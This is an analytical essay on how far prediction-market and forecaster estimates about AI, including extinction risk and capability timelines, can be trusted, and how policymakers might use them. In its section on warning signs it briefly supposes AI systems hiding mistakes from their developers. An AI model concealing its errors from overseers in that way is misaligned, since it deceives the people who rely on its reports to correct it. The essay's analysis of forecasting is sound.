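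| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the least worried member of the concerned group ended with a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. The researchers had picked people who disagreed, which explains the size of the gap but not why it hardly closed. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the public and political response to AI as the reason, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

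Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%, so the dispute wasn't mainly over whether a few people might survive a disaster.

The groups gave similar answers to some related questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a broader set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median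 sceptic expected this in 2450.

Group loyalty would not obviously produce this pattern. If participants were mainly showing which group they belonged to, we might expect them to disagree about anything that made AI sound dangerous. But they could also show loyalty through a single number, the chance of catastrophe this century, because people in these communities quote that figure to each other and are unlikely to judge anyone by a forecast for the next thousand years.

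Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants false names in their report, so nobody could use a forecast to impress the public. Participants could still try to impress each other, and the football experiments suggest that people can be loyal to a group even in private.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that factors unrelated to evidence may have influenced participants' beliefs. For both groups, one of the most informative signs about the risk was whether their own peers would change their minds. This might reflect social pressure, but the researchers think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign that something important had happened.

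Other research points to ordinary disagreement, though not decisively. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that the two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions, not moral values. This is weak evidence against signalling, since podcast guests would give factual arguments even if loyalty had drawn them to their position. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. They may be less concerned because they haven't encountered the arguments, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study the subject and spend time with others who share their views.

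### Signalling or belief?

The recruited forecasters had no market price to support, yet the concerned group's median forecast was 20%. Many Manifold users belong to or sympathise with the communities from which some of that group came. A price of 14% could therefore come from people betting on their honest opinion at a small loss. The studies don't rule out signalling, because loyalty may also have influenced participants' answers, but the price can be explained without it.

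A trade can also express a belief and send a signal at the same time. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and buys "yes" at 14%, expecting to lose the mana, is sincerely telling others what they believe. A trade signals something other than the trader's belief only when they push the price beyond their own estimate or buy without having one. The whale reports show at most that some traders accepted losses to keep prices where they wanted them, not that those traders thought the prices were too high.

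Comparing the whales' trades with their Metaculus forecasts could help show whether they are trading on their beliefs or as advocates. A whale who stops buying near 15% on every extinction question and gives a similar figure on Metaculus probably believes it. One who stops buying at the same price but gives 3% on Metaculus is more likely to be an advocate, unless they sell when the price rises.

For now, the best description of these markets is "mana-weighted polls", the phrase from the comment to Kendiukhov quoted earlier. Even that makes the price sound more representative than it is, because the respondents chose themselves and could bet as often as their mana allowed.

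## How accurate have crowds been on AI questions that have been settled?

Many questions about what AI can do and how much money it makes have already been settled, unlike the question of whether it will cause human extinction, which nobody would be alive to see resolve "yes". If enthusiasm or fear had pushed AI forecasts up, we should find that forecasters mostly expected more progress on the settled questions than actually occurred.

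The most direct test would compare the accuracy of prices on AI questions with their accuracy on other subjects, but neither Metaculus nor Manifold seems to have published a recent comparison. The best evidence comes instead from panels and surveys, where people give forecasts without trading.

### Most forecasters expected slower progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

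Todd's examples include scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which test AI on hard mathematics and programming problems. Another is the METR time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
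| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

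Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. He didn't know whether AI's faster improvement since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Some of the errors may look more one-sided than they were. Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach ten milestones in about 2030, and it reaches five of them early and five late. In 2026, only milestones reached early can have been settled, so the crowd seems to have underestimated progress even though its errors balance. The mathematics forecast has this problem. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2026, avoid it, but they were also too low. These results aren't independent,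 though, because the same burst of progress explains most of them. Most forecasters were right about the economy, where they expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

One well-known forecast erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a change they expected to take 12 months would take 16. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, though. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

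Overall, the panels' forecasts were too low, which is the opposite of what hype would produce. Enthusiasm may still have raised some forecasts that would otherwise have been even lower. The panels' errors also don't show that Manifold's AI prices were too low, because its traders are different people with different incentives.

### Did people close to AI do better?

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity allows a closer comparison between superforecasters and experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 measured AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

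| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but they surprised the superforecasters more. If the results were independent, multiplying their probabilities would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. Since all four depended on the same improvement in language models, it is safer to treat them as closer to one result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

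People who specialise in a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. This, rather than better judgement, could explain the experts' advantage on AI. In climate technology, experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and this made them less accurate. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

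Working in AI doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. The researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous mathematics problem had all published at leading AI conferences. Company leaders forecast much more accurately, though they know about unreleased systems and have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress.

These results count against the idea that belonging to an AI community generally makes people's judgement about AI worse. On capabilities, people close to the subject were mostly more accurate than detached forecasters, and their errors were not all in the same direction. Loyalty could still affect their forecasts of harm, because a high or low p(doom) is much more likely to win a group's approval than a forecast of a reading-test score.

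### The market on the extinction statement

People close to AI sometimes know things that other traders don't, and can profit from that knowledge on play-money markets such as Manifold. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days before it was published, a Manifold user who knew about the plan had opened three questions on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

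Manifold Markets' *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* reports that the May question opened at 50% and that traders who had seen no sign of a statement quickly pushed it down to 10%. One active user who worked on AI repeatedly spent about 300 mana, then worth $3, on "yes". Each purchase made the price jump, and other traders pushed it back down.

The creator then began buying "yes" too. Some traders feared that the creator would fraudulently resolve the question "yes" whatever happened. Manifold promised to correct a false resolution so that people could trade on what they believed. CAIS privately asked the creator to delete the question, and the creator sold their shares, which lowered the price for a while.

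On 23 May, another user who had seen the statement, its signatories and its release date told two others about it. All three bought heavily. They and other traders filled the comments with jokes and copied messages, and some people concluded that the price was high only because "yes" had become a meme. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply. The price settled near 50%.

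Jack, the site's top trader at the time, was 95% sure that someone had inside information. But he was unsure of the release date, put the chance of a statement by the end of May at 55%, and bet "no". He lost a lot of mana on that question and won some back on the other two. On the last day, a writer who had signed the statement saw it go live and bought "yes", moving the price from 59% to 92% at 10:06. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

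Joke purchases can push a price away from the truth, but in this case the jokes hid the fact that some buyers knew the answer. Anyone who dismissed the 50% price as a meme would have made a less accurate forecast. The price was too low partly because the insiders held back, so even play money gave them enough reason to plan their trades.

One of the insiders claimed that insiders trade heavily in many of Manifold's AI markets, but that is one person's impression, and this market probably became famous because it was unusual. Inside information also exists only where someone already knows or controls the answer. Signatories knew when the statement would appear, and employees may know when a model will launch, but nobody knows whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100.

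### Real money on AI companies

Insiders can earn much more when the market uses dollars. Markets on launch dates, funding rounds and model rankings usually concern a single company, and Bartlett and O'Hara found a greater risk from insiders in such markets.

AI is still a small part of real-money trading. Asterisk counted $25 million in AI markets. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports about $142 billion in trading on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly half of it in parlays, which combine several bets into one.

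Much of the newer activity is about what AI companies are worth. Unchained's *Polymarket Launches Private Company Prediction Markets Powered by Nasdaq Private Market Data* lists questions on whether Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 and whether it would overtake OpenAI. Polymarket offers such questions only to customers outside the United States, according to The Information. One of its popular questions on private companies, about SpaceX's market value, drew $3 million in trading.

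Prices on these questions respond to news, but the moves sometimes reverse. In 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business. Astral Codex Ten reports that Polymarket's chance of a $500 billion valuation fell from 90% to 76%, then rose back to 83%. A contract on another exchange, which tracks the company's expected value when it goes public, fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to its earlier level within a day or two. Because the two markets had different rules, their similar movements make it less likely that one group of excited traders caused the recovery.

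MNX, an exchange set up by two of Manifold's founders, offers a similar contract. The exchange collects orders for a fifth of a second and then processes them together, which removes most of the advantage of having the fastest computer. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a play-money market that tracks the MNX contract, showed a real-money price of $1.739 trillion on 18 November 2026. The play-money market had 104 traders and a volume of 3.3 million mana.

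Contracts on companies that remain private are hard to settle. In October 2026, MNX launched futures on OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot that run until the end of 2027. According to BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026), MNX will use valuations from funding rounds or private share sales if a company hasn't gone public by then, and can set the price itself as a last resort. Traders then have to forecast MNX's decision as well as the company's value. They can also bet up to three times what they deposit, so a fall of one-third wipes out the deposit of someone who bet the maximum on a rise. Some may have to sell after bad news even if they expect the price to recover.

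Definitions cause more trouble for questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Whether a company announces AGI depends on what it wants to say about its product, which may depend on its contracts and publicity. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters instead estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. This question can be settled clearly, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom's own standards for AGI.

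### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can forecast or trade without wanting to support a team. If such systems forecast well and have enough money, they could reduce the influence of traders who bet out of loyalty or as a joke.

Metaculus tests this with tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions as professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Ten professionals had three days to answer each of 99 questions, and the bots answered shortly before the deadline without seeing the professionals' forecasts. The organisers combined the answers of the ten best bots, which they had chosen by their results on other questions. If an event happened, the bot team's score was

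100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Converting each average score back to a ratio shows roughly how much probability the bots put on the correct answer, compared with the professionals. The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability as a share of professionals' |
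|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The difference in the last two tournaments was small enough to be due to chance. Individually, the best professionals were still ahead, and four of them beat every bot in the summer. Some of the questions were about AI, but the spring analysis compares results by question format, such as yes-or-no or numerical, not by subject.

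Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete with the best humans.

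Some of these systems already trade. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder was describing their own product, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to say so.

Successful bots could change a market's price. Suppose loyal traders with 3,000 mana between them trade as if the chance of an AI disaster were 30%, and bots with 1,000 mana put it at 10%. If both groups have logarithmic utility, the price is 25%. If the bots' wealth grows to 9,000 mana through good forecasts elsewhere, the price falls to 15%. Bots can also check thousands of neglected questions that no person would research for a few cents.

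However, automated traders were already active on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, and most of each price push remained after a week. Newer, better programs might correct prices faster, but only if the research costs less than they would earn from the correction. Reversing the five-point push in the earlier 1,000-share example would earn about half a cent in donations, and running an AI system on the question could easily cost more.

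Bots may also copy the crowd. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, including when traders overreact. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the argument fits Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which traders who learn from the price do less to correct it. If many bots treat a joke trade as news, they could make its effect last longer.

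Adding more bots doesn't always help either. In the summer tournament, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the combined forecast of the best ten. A market would reduce the weaker bots' influence as they lost money, but this would take a long time on a question that resolves in 2045.

Bots can also inherit forecasting habits that work badly for AI questions. Metaculus reminded its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most subjects, and about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved "no". But on AI progress, superforecasters made the mistake of expecting too little change.

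### Why a good record may not carry over to extinction

Even an excellent record on settled questions tests only part of a forecast about extinction. If AI could wipe out humanity only after it became more capable than people, then

chance of extinction = chance that AI becomes that capable × chance of extinction if it does

Benchmarks and release dates provide evidence about the first factor. In the eight-week debate described earlier, the sceptics and the concerned group gave similar probabilities for something close to that factor, 90% and 88%, but their final estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. Dividing each group's risk by its first figure gives a rough second factor of 0.1% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Two forecasters could therefore have the same record on capabilities while one puts the risk more than 150 times higher than the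 other.

The sceptics expected AI to transform the world much more slowly than the concerned group did. On the settled questions, AI progressed faster than most people forecast, which is some evidence against the sceptics' view. But fast progress on mathematics tests doesn't show whether people will keep control of the systems that pass them.

In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the data don't show whose view of the risk to trust. The settled questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, which makes this a weak test of whether people who understand AI progress also understand its dangers.

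AI forecasters have the same gap in their records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to find out how quickly this performance declines on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens. The second factor in the formula is a conditional question.

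Waiting for extinction questions to resolve won't settle how accurate crowds are on them. A question could resolve "no" whether the risk had been one in a million or one in three.

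## How should prices from these platforms be used in AI strategy?

Governments and researchers who plan for AI sometimes cite crowd forecasts, but in published examples they mostly use the numbers as background. In October 2023, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* noted that surveys put a 50% chance of human-level AI at dates between 2040 and 2068. It added that some prediction platforms expected AGI much sooner, citing a Metaculus question. The paper seems to have relied little on that forecast; it called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and gave policymakers five scenarios for 2030 instead of a date. The main paper for that year's AI summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, based its discussion of timelines on surveys of researchers and trends in computing costs.

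Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make more use of Metaculus in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND staff checked and revised it. According to the report, the Metaculus median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues rate the direction of this change as a robust signal because surveys and models of computing power moved the same way, but they give specific dates their lowest rating. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

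The public can see the same numbers in AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which arranges Metaculus and Manifold medians by date and warns that they have limited precision.

Funders have paid for forecasts, but that doesn't show they ever made or refused a grant because of one. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $2.75 million for Metaculus in April 2024, partly to help organisations working on AI and biosecurity make better decisions. Now called Coefficient Giving, it closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026 but still supports some forecasting through other funds. Its grantmakers also predict the outcomes of their own grants.

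Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes the only official AI company timeline its author knew of. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and cited an essay by its chief executive.

A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk that the site's forecasts have had "minimal institutional impact". That may change first in AI safety. Alexander argues that it is hard to interest politicians in forecasts, but rationalists and effective altruists are easy to persuade and heavily involved in AI safety, so good automated forecasts of AI could quickly reach people who make policy and grants. But many Manifold traders come from the same communities, so a grantmaker who reads a Manifold price may be seeing the opinions of colleagues and friends, and could mistake them for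 independent support.

### Six checks

Suppose Manifold has a question on whether any AI system will reach a certain benchmark score within six months, with a price of 8% and 40 traders. The table compares it with Manifold's real question on extinction from AI by 2100, using the June 2026 figures from earlier. Costs assume the same 1,000-share reserves as the earlier examples.

| Check | Benchmark question, 8% | Extinction question, 14% |
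|---|---|---|
| Can both sides collect? | Yes | Only "no" |
| When does it resolve, and who decides? | In six months, from a published score | In 2100, if anyone is left to decide |
| How many independent traders hold each side? | At most 40 in total | At most 814 in total |
| What would a five-point rise cost? | 92 mana | 81 mana |
| Does another platform agree? | Compare Metaculus, if it has the question | No: Metaculus has given 1.4% for extinction from any cause |
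| Who benefits from the number? | AI companies and their rivals | Campaigners for and against AI regulation |

The first check matters most. If one side can't collect its winnings, adding traders and making the price more expensive to move won't make it reflect what traders believe.

The later a question resolves, the less precisely its price measures traders' beliefs. If the benchmark question is priced at 8%, a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere gains from buying "no" only if they put the chance below about 5.7%, and from buying "yes" only if they put it above 8.2%. The cost of locking up money therefore hides a difference of only two or three points. At the same price, the 2100 question has no lower limit, because even a trader who is certain of survival would earn more elsewhere than by buying "no".

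A question's wording matters as much as the date. The creator of a Manifold question about the predictions in *AI 2027* decided that AI would count as doing everything a computer science degree teaches if there was "established consensus" that it can fully replace a junior software engineer. Traders therefore have to forecast how the creator will judge other people's opinions.

To check who holds the shares, a reader can calculate how concentrated they are. Suppose 11 of the 40 traders hold "yes", one of them with half the shares and the others with 5% each. Then

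1 ÷ (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²) = 3.6

so the "yes" side is about as concentrated as if 3.6 people held equal amounts. Even those people may not be independent if they all read the same blog.

The price history helps with the fourth check. Raising the benchmark price from 3% to 8% would have cost 119 mana, and pushes of this size often last for weeks. If one unexplained trade caused that jump, the past month's average price is a better guide than the latest price, although it will be slow to reflect real news.

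When no other platform has the question, an AI forecaster can give a cheap second opinion, but only if it hasn't copied the market. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

The last check shows how closely to examine the trading, but it can't prove that anyone has manipulated a price. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with a stake in AI companies may want to influence what others believe about timelines, and that thin markets on distant questions are especially vulnerable to rich traders.

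### Correcting the benchmark price

A reader could correct the 8% price for favorite-longshot bias. Le's average slope for markets more than a month from closing lowers it to 3.8%, while the slope for politics on Kalshi lowers it to 1.4% and the one for entertainment raises it to 8.7%. Which subject's slope the reader uses therefore matters more than whether they correct the price, and Le gives no slope for AI.

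A correction based on Kalshi prices may also be wrong for Manifold, which uses play money. Kalshi bettors may overpay for longshots because they want a large cash win. Manifold doesn't offer one, which would make the bias smaller there. But Manifold's formula means traders must spend a lot to push a low price down, and they earn little by doing so, which would make the bias larger.

On AI questions, the correction could move forecasts in the wrong direction. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Applying Le's average slope would have lowered the forecast to 2%. One surprise can't show that 5% was too low, but it fits the wider record of forecasters underestimating AI progress.

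A better correction would come from Manifold's own data. Researchers could collect resolved AI questions priced near 8% six months before closing and count how many resolved "yes". With 200 independent questions, chance would typically move the result by about two percentage points, so the test could roughly distinguish a true rate of 8% from one of 4%. But many AI questions depend on the same few model releases, so researchers would need more than 200 to reach that precision.

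Often the decision doesn't require a precise number. Suppose a company can avoid a $1 million loss by preparing for the benchmark result. If it cares only about average costs, preparing is worthwhile when

chance of the event > cost of preparing ÷ loss avoided

If preparing costs $10,000, the threshold is 1%, and the company should prepare whether the true chance is 1.4% or 8.7%. If it costs $50,000, the threshold is 5%, which falls between those two figures, so the company needs better evidence than this price.

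No similar correction works for the extinction question. Le's formula would turn 14% into 8.3%, but he estimated it from contracts that could pay either side. Planners can treat the 14% as a record of opinion among some Manifold users and test their plans against a wider range, such as the 0.12% and 20% medians from the eight-week debate. The market price adds nothing if a plan makes sense at both figures. If the plan makes sense at only one, planners have to assess the arguments themselves, since the price can't be used to resolve them.

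### Asking about warning signs

A platform can replace questions about extinction with questions about earlier events, so that whichever side is right can collect its winnings. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. They suggest watching for AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or that automate more than half of AI research.

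Short-term forecasts of this kind have a reasonable record. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on AI's prominence as a public issue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies one clear miss among the benchmarks, a median forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench that was 20 percentage points too low.

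A correct forecast of a score can still mislead if developers train their models for the test. Sarma and colleagues mention that the version of a model Meta submitted to the Arena leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

It is also hard to know how much a warning sign should change an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% and then sees AI systems hiding mistakes from their developers. If this behavior is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one, the risk rises to about 14%, but if it is equally likely in both, the risk stays at 5%. There is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate that ratio.

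### Paying people before the answer is known

The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky lets a pessimist collect by paying them first. If the pessimist receives $1, could earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere, and must repay *R* dollars after *T* years if the world survives, the deal is worthwhile when

chance of catastrophe > 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ ÷ *R*

This works over a decade but is awkward over longer periods. With a return of 5% a year above inflation, the pessimist would have to promise to repay about 42 times the loan in 2100 for accepting the bet to imply that they put the risk above 14%. The optimist would have to trust the pessimist's heirs to pay. A platform can't solve this by holding the repayment in advance, because the pessimist has to be free to spend the money. The pessimist could pledge a house and keep living in it, but few people would do that to express a probability.

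Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues used in the 2022 tournament, avoids debt by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. If the others are well informed and honest, thinking carefully about the real risk is a good way to predict what they will say. But the method is worse at rewarding knowledge that only one forecaster has. If a researcher has private evidence that the risk is 10% but expects everyone else to say 1%, they earn the most by predicting 1%.

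Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed a self-resolving market to make better use of new information. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before making their own. After each turn, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organisers then score the earlier forecasts against the final one instead of the real outcome, and pay the last few forecasters a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen the most information, so an early forecaster who reveals good evidence can expect the final forecast to reflect it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each person's best strategy if they expect everyone else to be honest.

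That condition is hard to meet for a question about AI risk. A forecaster who expects the remaining participants to copy a popular figure can profit by copying it too. If a community has settled on 20%, its members could keep rewarding each other for saying 20%, whether or not they believe it. Organisers could recruit people with different views and keep the order of participation secret, but they would have no outcome to check the result against.

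### Letting a later panel decide

The Manifold user Isaac King, who wrote the question *If humanity survives to 2100*, plans to resolve it in 2100 by asking philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligent AIs what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction or a worse fate from AI before 2075. Because the answer will be a probability rather than "yes" or "no", people who expected a high risk can win even if humanity survives. In September 2025, the question had a price of 38% and apparently only 17 traders.

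A commenter objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, since the experts will know that humanity survived. Even unbiased experts would face a selection problem. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, with an 80% risk of extinction, or easy to control, with no risk. The overall risk is 40%. But humanity survives in all the easy cases and only a fifth of the hard ones, so five-sixths of the surviving worlds are easy. If experts later learn which kind of world they live in and answer accordingly, their average answer across the surviving worlds is 80% ÷ 6, or about 13%.

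A trader who wants to win should therefore bet on 13%, even if they believe the risk is 40%. King's question is what probability was "correct" to assign in 2023, so careful experts might set aside what they learned later. Traders would have to predict whether the experts will do this, and then wait until 2100 for the result.

### Paying for more trading

A sponsor can also add money to a market so that traders earn more by correcting it. Suppose someone deposits $10,000 in an automated market maker for the benchmark question at a price of 50%, and the price later reaches 8% when the correct probability is 4%. A trader would need about $15,100 to push the price down to 4%, and would make an expected profit of about $270. That profit might pay for a few hours of research, but the trader has to risk about 56 times as much to earn it.

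Subsidies should therefore help most on questions that will resolve soon and have a probability far from zero. They can't fix the payoff problem on extinction questions, and they increase the amount that insiders, or people who can influence the result, can win.

### Forecasting the effect of a policy

A strategist usually wants to know what would happen under different policies. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how likely an AI disaster is if the government passes a certain law. But platforms normally refund trades if the condition isn't met, so people have little reason to research a law that probably won't pass.

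Even accurate answers can be misleading, because they show correlation and not cause. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then stay bad after its victory, although the party didn't cause the problem. The same can happen with AI laws if governments pass them in response to alarming incidents. Suppose a law halves the risk of disaster in every situation:

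| Situation | Chance of situation | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incidents | 30% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| No incidents | 70% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

A perfectly accurate market would give an 8.0% chance of disaster if the law passes and 3.6% if it doesn't. The law appears to more than double the risk because it usually passes when the situation is already dangerous.

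Asking separately about each situation would reveal the benefit, but ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, far too many for human traders. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could forecast every combination and notes that at least one company tries something similar. But about a year before he wrote, AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A good result there would not show that the method works for real governments.

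### Why a thin market makes a poor trigger

Suppose a government promises to pause AI training whenever the price in a real-money market implies more than a 10% chance of an AI disaster within five years. People would then have a reason to move the price besides the market's payout.

In a market with 1,000-share reserves, a supporter of a pause could raise the price from 8% to 10% with about $38. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could lower it from 12% to 9% with about $470. If the true probability was 12%, the company's expected loss would be only $8, because the shares it bought would probably pay out. With reserves a thousand times larger, the expected loss would still be only about $8,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major product. Other traders might move the price back, but the company could lower it again.

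The rule would cause trouble even if nobody manipulated the price. Suppose the risk is 12% without a pause and 4% with one. A price of 12% would be too high because traders would expect a pause, and a price of 4% would be too low because they would expect none. No price can match the risk if the rule is followed. Asking traders to forecast the risk without a pause would avoid this contradiction but bring back the problems of conditional markets.

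Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires" more generally. They note that AI systems have already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single threshold caused a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance and disagree about what it means when AI reaches it. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to prompt a reassessment, and base security measures on what AI systems have demonstrably done.

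A market price can prompt a review. If officials promise only to investigate a sharp rise, a manipulator gains much less by causing one, and the officials can check who traded and whether prices on other platforms also rose. False alarms would still waste their time, so they could require the price to stay high for several weeks before investigating.

### Would experts do better?

If policymakers reject every flawed price, they could end up relying on expert forecasts that are worse. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines that found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Experts' answers also depend heavily on the question asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116.

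Describing probabilities in words can hide even larger differences. The UK government's Annex A says that many experts consider an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". A scale in the same paper defines that phrase as 10% to 20%, which includes Manifold's 14%, but some of the experts may have meant one in a million. A published probability avoids this confusion, and if the question resolves, everyone can see how far off it was.

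Prediction markets can also provide a timely check on expert opinion. According to Asterisk, many Middle East specialists dismissed the possibility of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, while prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week. It later emerged that bombers were already on their way. Asterisk adds that widely reported prices can give people a shared starting point for discussion, which private advice can't.

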